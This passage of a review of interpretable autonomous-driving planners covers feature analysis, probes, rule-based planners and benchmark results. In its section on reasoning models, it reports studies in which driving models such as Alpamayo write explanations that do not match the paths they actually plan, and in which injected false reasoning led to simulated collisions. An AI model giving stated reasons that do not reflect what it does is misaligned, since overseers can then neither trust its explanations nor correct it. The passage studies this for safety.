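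The camera matters in some scenes. When the researchers edited a picture to turn green traffic lights red, the selected path changed from driving on to stopping. Adding a stop sign shortened the path. They recorded which features responded to edits like these, then raised those features directly and measured braking. If a feature that responds to a red light represents "stop", raising it should make the car brake harder. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation. The paper describes steering the model through these features as predictable, but acknowledges that some of them do not have a clear effect on braking.

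The team also used the features to improve the planner by training a small additional network to predict and correct errors in its estimates. This reduced the selected path's average distance from the human path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres on a model with an average error of 1.40 metres. A version that used the raw activations, without the autoencoder, achieved 80% of this gain. All the tests were open-loop, so nobody knows how the changes would affect closed-loop driving.

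### Correlations that pose as causes

Motzkus and Bernhard studied larger models that give each candidate path a driving score. One model, GTRS, has a separate output for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. They inserted an autoencoder just before these outputs. To find which features mattered, they replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how much each output changed.

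A group of features that responded to a car ahead affected every part of the score. Some of this makes sense, because a car in front limits progress and creates a risk of collision. The same features appropriately had a much stronger effect on the collision outputs for paths likely to hit that car. But one of them also influenced the traffic-light output. In the recordings, a car close ahead often means that both cars are approaching a junction, so the model had learned to associate the car with obeying the light. This shortcut works as long as the driver in front obeys the light, but if that driver runs a red light, a planner that relies on the shortcut may score following the car too highly.

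The researchers then suppressed three features. They chose them for their influence on the scores, not because they had identified a bad driving rule. One had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The results on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving, were as follows, with 1 as the best possible score:

| Measure | With autoencoder | After suppressing three features |
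|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original model scored 0.524, so inserting the autoencoder lowered the score by 0.028 and the net improvement was 0.069. The car also became more cautious and made less progress. Some of the improvement may have little to do with which features were suppressed. When Motzkus and Bernhard inserted a larger autoencoder with 1,024 features, the score rose to 0.552 without suppressing any features, which suggests that disturbing the activations alone can move the score by a few hundredths in either direction.

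The suppressed features did not include the one behind the traffic-light shortcut, and the traffic-light score barely changed. The researchers had therefore understood one fault but improved the planner's score by removing something else. This may be a good way to tune a planner, but it differs from reading a rule, judging it dangerous and deleting it.

The researchers' most straightforward finding was that another model, iPAD, appears to ignore its rear camera. Removing the camera's image left the features unchanged, and they found no measurable influence on the model's predictions. They suspect that other models trained on the same data may ignore the camera too. Someone who saw only the list of sensors would assume that the planner used the view behind the car.

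Even so, Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies language models, also found it difficult to fully explain a network's mechanisms.

### When a model registers danger

A researcher who already knows what to look for can use a simpler tool, a linear probe, which is a small classifier that predicts one specific fact from a network's activations. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide. If a probe predicts this better from the activations than from the raw inputs, the network has probably computed something about the vehicle's future movement.

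They applied the method to planners trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning, which received data on surrounding vehicles and the map instead of camera images. With more training data, the planners became better at disregarding distant vehicles, but they were much worse at picking out the dangerous one. In simulated near-collisions, the signal for the vehicle about to be hit became strong only in the last second, while a car at 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop, even under firm braking. The planner trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar delay, though the evidence for it is thinner because it crashed far less often.

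In another experiment, the planners drove worse and left the road more often when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. This fits with Motzkus and Bernhard's observation that a car ahead affected GTRS's score for staying on the drivable road. A planner may be using other cars as a guide to where the road goes.

A probe can detect information that the planner never uses, so Jeon and colleagues also changed the information to see what happened. They took the activations g for a nearby vehicle and added the probe's weights w for a different future position, multiplied by a strength α:

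g′ = g + αw

In most cases, the researchers moved the predicted vehicle into the car's own path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In the rest, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one imitation planner, 40 of 64 for another and 37 of 58 for the planner trained by reinforcement learning. Corrections often led to a more appropriate plan, which supports the view that prediction errors cause some planning errors, but only 34 of the 181 cases were corrections. The researchers also measured the new plan with a second probe, so the experiment shows that the planner's internal state changed, not that the car avoided a crash in simulation.

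### Reasons written beside the plan

Models that write out their reasoning, called vision-language-action models, seem to avoid all this work, since anyone can read a sentence. Outside tests often use NVIDIA's Alpamayo family because its weights are public. NVIDIA is also preparing such models for use in vehicles, and its *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) deals with the limited computing power and time on board.

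*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains how Alpamayo works. A vision-language model takes in several camera pictures, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It writes a "chain of causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. A separate network generates the path, using the vision-language model's internal results for both the pictures and the text. The written reason can therefore influence the path, but the network can also generate a path without relying on it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a staged training process that includes strengthening the reasoning and aligning it with the model's output.

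The reasons themselves are often wrong. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of the reasons unreliable. Most of the unreliable ones contained a claim the pictures did not support, such as placing a vehicle directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Reasons for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

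In 26 of the 100 cases with a reliable reason, the path did not match the reason. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, but a car that relied on it alone would have missed two of the nine unsafe paths. The researchers chose scenes for variety and one person labelled most of them, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

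Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, found far less agreement. In their collection of rare situations, such as accidents and road closures, the planned path carried out all the stated actions in 14% of scenarios for Alpamayo 2 and 16% for Alpamayo 1.5. Their standard was stricter, because one wrong steering or acceleration action failed a scenario and they didn't first remove unreliable reasons. When they counted actions individually, 56% matched for Alpamayo 2. It was the best planner of the ten they tested, so its driving had improved since Alpamayo 1.5, but it was no better at following its stated actions.

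In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared the direction, left or right, in each model's written output with the side on which its path ended. The two matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, slightly less often than chance would predict. For AutoVLA, they matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. The check may misjudge small manoeuvres on bends, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane can still end up further right if the road curves right. Yu and colleagues measured movement relative to the lane for this reason. But road curvature would not explain why Alpamayo 1.5's reasons so often failed to match its paths in the other tests.

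Even if a model's stated reason matched its path, that would not prove the reason caused the path, since both could come from the same camera images. To test for cause, researchers have to change the written reason while keeping the images the same. Wagner and colleagues hid the written reasoning from Alpamayo's path generator, and planning scores stayed almost the same or rose slightly. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the model's reason with reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical, and the reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues, however, found some influence on the same model. Rewriting the decision moved its path up to 19% as much as blanking out the cameras did.

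In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion. They inserted false reasoning text into Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove on an empty road in the CARLA simulator. When the text described a car ahead, the model travelled 20 metres less over about six seconds than it otherwise would have. They then added an obstacle and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four, although it had stopped every time when using its own text. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

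The likely explanation is that CARLA's simulated images look unlike the real video NVIDIA trained the model on. Nguyen and colleagues think this weakened the model's vision and gave the text more influence, so they treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. If they are right, the model's written reasons affect its driving most in unfamiliar surroundings, where they are also more likely to be wrong. On one empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text about nonexistent speed bumps and animals and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

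The same tests included ORION, whose text agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did. Yet shuffling the words of one of ORION's explanations did not change the explanation's effect on its path, and repeating the single word "depicts" had an even stronger effect. An engineer who judged the two models only by how often their text matched their actions would have trusted the wrong model's explanations.

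Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithful and robust reasoning. The more the planned path depends on the reasoning text, the better the text explains the path, but the more harm a false statement can do, including causing a crash. For Alpamayo, ignoring the text may even be sensible. Wagner and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 2's stated and planned actions differed, the stated actions scored better in only 38% of cases, excluding ties. For most of the other models they tested, the stated actions were usually better.

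### Finding, repairing and excluding faults

These methods are best at finding faults. They exposed an unused camera, a false traffic-light cue, late recognition of danger and explanations that did not match the path. Engineers can act on all of these before a car goes on sale. But the methods reveal a fault only if the scenes researchers examine trigger it. If an autoencoder is trained on recordings without a police officer directing traffic, nothing in its training data would lead it to develop a feature for one, so it does not solve the problem of missing rules.

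The evidence for repair is weaker. Suppressing features improved GTRS's score, but Motzkus and Bernhard also found several car-ahead features with partly overlapping information, so removing one could leave the same shortcut in another. Jeon and colleagues could correct a prediction because they knew from the recording where the other vehicle would go, information that a car in traffic doesn't have. Retraining can help too, but *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning did not substantially restore the link between reasoning and planning in the models it studied.

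Engineers can only exclude a fault in advance by changing the design so that the fault cannot occur. They could prevent the traffic-light shortcut, for example, by calculating that score only from the detected colour of the light, with no information about the car ahead. This would make the design inherently safe with respect to that shortcut, but the score could no longer reflect the behaviour of other traffic, which is useful evidence when a lorry hides the light.

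Most current methods do not ensure that a driving model uses its written reasoning to choose a path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes the reasons used in training from the internal records of a rule-based planner, so each training example includes the planner's actual basis for the path. The trained network could still learn to produce a path without using the reason. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), methods of this kind measure or encourage consistency between the reasoning and the path, while guarantees come mainly from rule-based components outside the model.

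Wagner and colleagues tested one such component. They extracted the steering and acceleration actions from the text and used a simple model of vehicle motion to turn them into a path, which replaced the one the network had generated. For Alpamayo 2, the share of stated actions that matched the path rose from 56% to 96%, but the planning score fell from 5.06 to 4.69 out of 10. This design largely excludes the hazard of a car acting differently from its stated actions. It doesn't explain why the network produced that text, and the car will still drive on if the text wrongly describes the road as clear.

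## Planners whose rules can be read

Engineers write a rule-based planner's decision rule themselves, so its decisions need no separate explanation. Rule-based planners also provide the most direct evidence on whether a planner with readable rules can drive well enough, because researchers have tested them against learned planners in the same simulated traffic.

### How a rule-based planner chooses

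Most rule-based planners repeat four steps several times a second. They find a path to follow, generate candidate motions along it, discard those that would hit other road users at their forecast positions, and pick the remaining one with the best score.

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested four textbook methods for finding a path and four for planning the motion. The simplest path is a reference line that follows the lane. A* divides the area around the car into a grid and finds the route with the lowest total penalty through squares without obstacles. Hybrid A* searches only arcs that a car can steer and checks that the whole vehicle fits. RRT* grows a tree of random path segments towards the goal.

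To plan the car's motion, a lattice planner creates many smooth curves with different sideways positions, durations and final speeds. An optimiser starts from a few rough guesses and adjusts the steering and acceleration until the cost stops falling. An s–t search keeps the path fixed and plans only how far along it the car should be at each moment. The dynamic window approach compares the arcs the car could be driving within the next half second.

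The cyclist from earlier makes a small example. The rider is 25 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second towards a van that blocks the bike lane. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and another car is approaching in the oncoming lane. The prediction system forecasts that the rider will swing out, and the planner compares three candidates over the next five seconds:

cost = 7 × closeness to a collision + 5 × lost progress + 2 × discomfort

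The weights come from the planner *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). The penalties, which run from 0 to 1, are invented for this example.

| Candidate | Hits a forecast position? | Closeness | Lost progress | Discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | Yes, the rider's | – | – | – | Discarded |
| Slow down and follow | No | 7 × 0 = 0 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.7 |
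| Pass in the oncoming lane | No | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 | 5 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 4.1 |

Following the rider has a progress penalty of 0.3 because the car covers 35 metres instead of 50. Passing has a closeness penalty of 0.5 because it would bring the car within 1.5 seconds of hitting the oncoming car, half of a three-second limit. The planner therefore slows the car down.

An engineer can also work out what would have changed the decision. The planner would pass if there were no oncoming car, because passing would then have a cost of only 0.6. With the car there, it would pass only if the weight on closeness fell below 2.2.

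### PDM-Closed and nuPlan

The best-known planner of this kind is PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues built for the nuPlan benchmark in 2023. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model, the old car-following formula that had already done well in their closed-loop tests:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

The left side is the car's acceleration. On the right, v is its speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* the safety margin. Engineers choose a, the maximum acceleration, and δ, which controls how sharply the car eases off near its target speed. Suppose a is 1 m/s², v₀ is 14 m/s, δ is 4 and s* is 10 metres. At 10 m/s, the car speeds up at about 0.5 m/s² if the gap is 20 metres, brakes gently if it is 10 metres, and brakes at about 3.3 m/s² if it is 5 metres.

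A single target speed made the car either too aggressive or too slow, depending on the scenario. PDM-Closed therefore applies the formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. It combines each speed with three positions, on the centre line and one metre to either side, which gives 15 candidates. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction. It then simulates each candidate for four seconds, scores it on progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and selects the best. If that one would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

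In closed-loop tests with reacting traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100, compared with 77 for the original formula and 72 for the best learned planner tested. The score fell to 89 without the sideways positions, to 88 without the range of speeds and to 86 without the forecasts, so even very crude forecasts helped.

A related planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. It added a neural network, but in the final version the network could change only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller ignored. The network therefore improved the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

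PDM-Closed had an advantage because its scoring function closely resembles the one nuPlan uses to grade planners. Look's results suggest this was not the main reason for its success. His lattice planner uses its own scoring function and still reached 90.0 in the nuPlan test where other traffic replays its recorded movements, against 92.8 for PDM-Closed. Both planners relied on a detailed map, which may not be available on every road.

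### Where the ranking stands

Learned planners have improved since 2023. The table gives closed-loop scores with reacting traffic, taken from Le Large and colleagues and from *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026). Val14 has 1,118 mostly ordinary scenarios, Test14-hard has difficult ones, and interPlan adds problems such as crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers. A dash means neither paper gives a score.

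| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77.3 | 62.3 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| RAD | Rules | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 | 25 |
| LAD | Learned | 78.4 | 70.8 | 40 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | – | – |
| RAD-LAD | Both | 92.4 | 81.4 | 74 |
| Mosaic | Both | 94.2 | – | 54 |

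Rules alone no longer beat every learned planner on ordinary scenarios. GIGAFLOW, trained by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic without any of nuPlan's recordings, outscores the rule-based PDM-Closed on Val14. Diffusion Planner, trained by imitation, still scores about nine points below PDM-Closed.

Planners that combine learning with rules lead on all three sets. On Test14-hard, for instance, Diffusion Planner's score rises from 69.2 to 82.0 when a rule-based step refines its paths. The differences among the top Val14 scores are probably too small to indicate much about safety. In the version with recorded traffic, replaying the human driver's path scores about 94, less than Mosaic's 95.6.

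A mixed planner such as Mosaic is only partly readable, because an engineer can see why it chose a neural network's plan but not why the network generated that plan. Mosaic runs PDM-Closed beside a learned planner, FlowDrive*. After checking both plans for collisions, it scores them using the weights from the cyclist example. PDM-Closed's plan scored higher in 28.8% of time steps and FlowDrive*'s in 18.6%. The rest were ties, in which Mosaic uses FlowDrive*'s plan by default.

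*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that the designers of Test14-hard picked the scenarios in which PDM-Closed did worst, which biases any comparison with that planner. RAD, a rule-based planner by Ghosh and colleagues, can use neighbouring lanes and searches for a new route at every step, whereas PDM-Closed cannot change lanes and fixes its route at the start. With these and a few other additions, RAD scored five points more than PDM-Closed on Test14-hard and 30 points more on interPlan. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many of the "hard" scenarios were hard mainly because PDM-Closed lacked basic abilities.

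### Sixteen textbook planners on one model's perception

nuPlan supplies perfect information about objects, so its scores don't show how a readable planner would drive with the output of a real perception network. Look's November 2026 experiment tested this with UniAD, an end-to-end model that produces some readable outputs before its plan, including detected vehicles, forecasts of their movements and a mask of the drivable road.

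Look replaced only UniAD's final plan and left the rest of the system unchanged. He combined each of the four path methods with each of the four motion methods to make sixteen planners. Their inputs were UniAD's outputs, the car's own motion and a command to go left, right or straight on, with no detailed map. Like UniAD's own planner, they sent six points, half a second apart, to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

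The tests ran in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that turns recordings of real drives into realistic camera images and inserts extra cars. Each run ended when the car crashed, left the route, completed the route or reached a time limit of about 100 seconds. The score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping clear of imminent collisions and driving comfortably.

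UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower. The best, hybrid A* with the optimiser, scored 41.8, and RRT* with the optimiser scored 41.0. The worst, A* with the s–t search, scored 26.2. The s–t planners barely accelerated from their starting speed, so they completed little of the route.

The best planner's gain depended heavily on what the inserted car did. The last column gives the gain with one standard error:

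| Inserted car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Coming towards the vehicle | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing its path | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Driving the same way | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

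The large gains are consistent with how the planner works. Hybrid A* treats a stationary car as an obstacle and finds a path around it. The textbook planner hit the stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. The optimiser compares its own car's planned position with each moving car's forecast position at the same moment, so it can make room for an oncoming car or wait.

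The textbook planner brought no gain against cars that steered at the vehicle, because UniAD did not forecast the turn. Whether the vehicle escaped then depended largely on timing. In the textbook planner's worst losses, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the textbook planner was still in its way. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's road mask often missed the branch it needed.

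UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner finished the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look could not tell whether perception, planning or both were at fault in those runs because he did not run the planners on the true positions of the objects. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner hit no car but did not finish the route.

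Slower driving alone doesn't explain why the textbook planner won. It did start more gently, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. But it gained more in scenarios where the two planners' speeds were similar over the first four seconds (14.6 points) than in those where it was much slower (4.0 points).

The headline gain of almost ten points comes from the best of sixteen planners, so it probably overstates what a readable planner would gain elsewhere. Someone choosing a planner in advance might well have picked the lattice on the reference line, which had the smallest distance error in Look's open-loop test and the best scores of the sixteen on nuPlan. It gained only 2.8 points on HUGSIM, which could be chance. The sixteen planners averaged 33.5, just 1.5 points above UniAD's planner. But Look reused the settings from his open-loop tests without tuning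 them on HUGSIM, so careful tuning might raise the scores.

The experiment tested only one end-to-end model, and one with a stronger learned planner might give a different result. HUGSIM inserted cars but no pedestrians or cyclists, and its score does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane. Many scenarios are variants of the same scenes, so the standard errors are probably too small.

A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, more than any of the textbook planners. It did better in the easy and medium scenarios, but in the hard ones it scored 30.6, against 34.8 for the best textbook planner. An end-to-end model can therefore outscore a textbook planner that relies on UniAD's perception, but because WA-JEPA's perception and planning are both different, the comparison doesn't show which one raised the score.

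### Cost maps that people can look at

Engineers can also keep the last step readable, choosing the candidate with the lowest cost, and let a network learn the costs. A team at Uber presented such a planner in 2019, and Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, describe how it works. The network takes in lidar data and a detailed map. It produces a cost map for each of several moments over the next three seconds, which gives every position on and around the road a number for how bad it would be to be there at that time. The planner samples many paths that the car could physically drive, adds up the costs along each one and selects the cheapest:

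s* = argmin over s of Σ cᵗ(sᵗ)

Here sᵗ is the car's position at time t on path s, and cᵗ is the cost map for that time.

Nobody can specify the correct cost of every position on a road, so the network learned from human driving. Training pushed the cost of the human driver's path below that of randomly sampled paths. The required gap was larger for paths that hit another vehicle or broke a traffic rule, for example by running a red light. When the researchers trained the network without this larger gap, the share of planned paths that would hit another vehicle within three seconds rose from 0.78% to 1.40%.

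The share was 2.21% when the same path-sampling method used a hand-written cost, and 1.72% for a network that imitated human driving directly. But the hand-written cost was very crude, assigning 0 to roads the car could take, 255 to detected objects and 100 to everything else. The result, which comes from an open-loop test, favours learned costs over this formula but doesn't show that they beat a carefully designed planner such as PDM-Closed.

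An engineer can look at the cost map and see, for example, two corridors with low values, one for staying in the lane and one for changing lanes. Unlike a saliency map, the cost map directly determines which path the car takes. But the network that produces it is opaque, so the map shows which positions the network scores as dangerous without showing why.

The network also detects vehicles and forecasts their movements, but in a separate branch, so it could detect a vehicle and still give that position a low cost. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by having the network forecast which areas other road users will occupy and using that forecast directly as a cost. If the car then plans a path through an area forecast to be occupied, an engineer can see that the other costs outweighed the forecast.

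### Readable planning and prediction at Five

The British company Five tried to make both planning and prediction easier to check. In *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should build safety requirements into a planner from the start, instead of tuning rules by hand and testing for safety afterwards. Their planner has hard constraints, such as staying within the road boundaries and not hitting anyone, and soft constraints, such as making steady progress without sudden movements. A comfortable path cannot make up for a broken hard constraint, as it might if the planner scored paths by a simple sum of penalties.

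A solver may fail on the full optimisation problem, or find only a poor solution, if it starts from a bad guess. Five's planner therefore solves a simplified version first and uses the answer as the starting point for the full version. The simplified version can also include traffic rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. Someone first has to state the rules precisely. For example, under the UK Highway Code drivers should return to the left soon after overtaking but not cut in, and a planner needs this expressed in seconds and metres.

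This method was too slow for fast, busy traffic. In a version called PILOT, a neural network learned to imitate the slow planner and supplied an initial path, which a faster optimiser then corrected. If the optimiser does not find a solution in time, the planner cannot guarantee that the path meets every requirement. Five called its approach "safe-by-design", but in Kletz's terms a hard constraint is still a control, because it protects people only when perception and prediction are right.

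Five and the University of Edinburgh developed *GRIT*, which uses small decision trees to estimate where another vehicle is heading (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021). Each tree covers one possible destination, such as an exit from a junction. The tree starts with a value of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight at each branch. For a vehicle that might go straight on, being in the correct lane multiplies the value by 1.97 and pointing slightly to the left multiplies it by 0.30, which gives about 0.3. GRIT combines the results with how often vehicles choose each exit to get probabilities.

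The researchers translated the trees into logic and used a solver to check whether stated properties always held. One property concerned a vehicle that has stopped with nothing stopped in front of it. Its driver may be waiting to turn, so the presence of an oncoming vehicle should never lower the estimated likelihood that the stopped vehicle will turn across the oncoming vehicle's lane. The solver proved this property for 44 of 47 trees. Checking a property took about 65 milliseconds per tree.

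Failed proofs were also useful. The researchers expected that a vehicle in the lane for going straight on would always be most likely to go straight on. The solver found a counterexample in which the vehicle had stopped far from the junction, pointing slightly left, and GRIT gave a left turn a probability of 80%. The researchers decided that GRIT's prediction was reasonable and their own expectation was wrong. They then proved a weaker property, that the probability of going straight on in that lane is always at least 20%.

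Despite its readability, GRIT was about as accurate as a neural network at two of the four locations tested and slightly less accurate at the other two. But the researchers trained and tested it at the same four locations, so its accuracy at an unfamiliar junction is unknown. Hawasly and colleagues regard interpretability as necessary but not sufficient for safe prediction.

### Negotiation, multiplying rules and wrong forecasts

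Critics of hand-written planners argue that these planners cannot negotiate. When parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, a driver may edge forward to see whether the oncoming driver gives way. PDM-Closed cannot plan this because it forecasts that the other car will keep the same speed whatever PDM-Closed does. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), the paper that introduced interPlan, found that PDM-Closed got past a parked car in only the easiest of ten overtaking scenarios, which had no oncoming traffic. Ghosh and colleagues, whose RAD planner relies on rules, also think better rules probably cannot resolve situations with unclear right of way or social conventions.

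The planner cannot negotiate because its forecast and its choice of candidates are too simple, but a readable planner can use more sophisticated versions of both. Another of Five's systems, IGP2, works out which destination would make each vehicle's movements rational, then simulates different sequences of manoeuvres to find the best one for its own car. An extension of IGP2 can also infer hidden objects. If a car ahead brakes for no visible reason, the system raises its estimate of the probability that something is hidden from view.

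Learned planners have not clearly solved the problem either. LAD, which uses a language model, scored 40 on interPlan, and adding it to RAD raised the score only from 72 to 74. These scores are weak evidence about how well planners negotiate for space, because the other cars in nuPlan's reactive tests follow the Intelligent Driver Model and behave far too passively, as Dauner and colleagues acknowledge. Readable planners may be able to negotiate, but these benchmarks do not show that they can.

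Another worry is that every new situation will need a new rule, until nobody can understand them all. RAD gives this some support, because when something blocks the road, it reduces its penalties for driving on the wrong side and for leaving the drivable area so that it can get past. This improves its performance on interPlan, but a reviewer also has to check when the exception applies and what happens if the planner mistakes a queue of traffic for an obstruction.

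A planner based on costs needs far fewer rules than there are situations. For example, it needs no special rule for a van with its loading ramp down, as long as perception reports the ramp as an obstacle, because the same collision check and costs apply. Other situations need their own rule, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The exact weights may matter less than expected. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled Mosaic's two main weights, its score on Val14 changed by at most 0.33 points. The score is an average, so a particular decision could still change, and engineers would need to search for such cases with software as well as read the formula.

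The most serious weakness of a readable planner is that a wrong forecast can lead it to choose a dangerous plan. Suppose the planner in the cyclist example used PDM-Closed's forecast, that everyone continues at the same speed and in the same direction. It would predict that the rider continues along the bike lane, straight through the parked van. Keeping speed and lane would no longer hit a forecast position, and it would cost 0 because it loses no progress and causes no discomfort. The planner would therefore choose the most dangerous of the three candidates, even though its cost formula was the same. It would revise the plan a moment later with a new forecast, but by then the car would be closer to the rider.

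Le Large and colleagues examined Mosaic's 16 remaining at-fault collisions on Val14. They attributed ten to faults in the benchmark that made the collisions unavoidable for any planner, and two to the way the benchmark assigns blame. The other four came from the constant-speed forecast and errors in the recorded objects.

Learned planners can suffer from bad forecasts too, and UniAD's own planner scored only 13.9 against cars that steered at it. With a readable planner, engineers can at least locate the fault. They can compare the forecast with what the rider did, then rerun the decision with a corrected forecast to see whether the planner would have slowed down. If it would have, they can improve the prediction system and leave the cost formula alone. Because this analysis takes place after a crash, it can only help prevent later ones.

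## Perception that people can check

A readable planner can only respond to what the perception network detects. Suppose engineers have read and approved every weight in the cost formula from the cyclist example. A woman then steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead, and the network misses her. The planner treats the space where she is standing as free and keeps the car's speed and lane, as it would with the wrong forecast for the cyclist. The car hits her, even though an engineer who checks the planner's decision afterwards can confirm that each step was correct for the input.

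An opaque planner working from the same list of objects would do no better. An end-to-end model might do better because it also has the raw image, but nobody could rely on that.

Engineers can't write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian. A camera image of two million pixels contains about six million numbers, none of which is meaningful alone. A rule such as "an upright shape with two legs" misses a wheelchair user, someone crouching to tie a shoe and a person half hidden by a parked car. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network learns its classes from training data, not from a formal specification. What it learns may therefore differ from what its designers meant, and they have no exact definition to check it against.

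Models that people can read also do badly on images. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes linear models as poor at complex problems with many inputs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) reports that neural networks outperform traditional computer vision at detecting pedestrians.

### Asking whether something is there

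One way around this problem is to give the perception system an easier task. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know which space is occupied, but not what is occupying it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) expresses this mathematically. If O₁ to O_M are the areas that M obstacles occupy, the car can avoid them all without labelling them by staying out of the combined area, O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_M.

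They therefore count an obstacle as detected if the system correctly identifies the distance to its nearest point and a line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting it. Underestimating the distance only makes the car more cautious, but overestimating it is dangerous, so they allow an error of at most 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance. Engineers can test a system against this definition, but not against "looks like a pedestrian".

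The researchers applied the definition to Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry and no trained network. A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. On a flat road, neighbouring beams land at the same height, so a line between the two points is level. When the next beam hits something upright, the line becomes steep. Starting from the lowest beam, the algorithm calculates the slope α between each pair of neighbouring points and marks a point as an obstacle if the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10°:

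|αᵣ − αᵣ₋₁| > 10°

It then treats every higher point in the same column as an obstacle too.

Bansal and colleagues proved that the algorithm always detects an upright obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle has a slope α, and the line between the two points on the obstacle has a slope of 90°. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if α is above the threshold.

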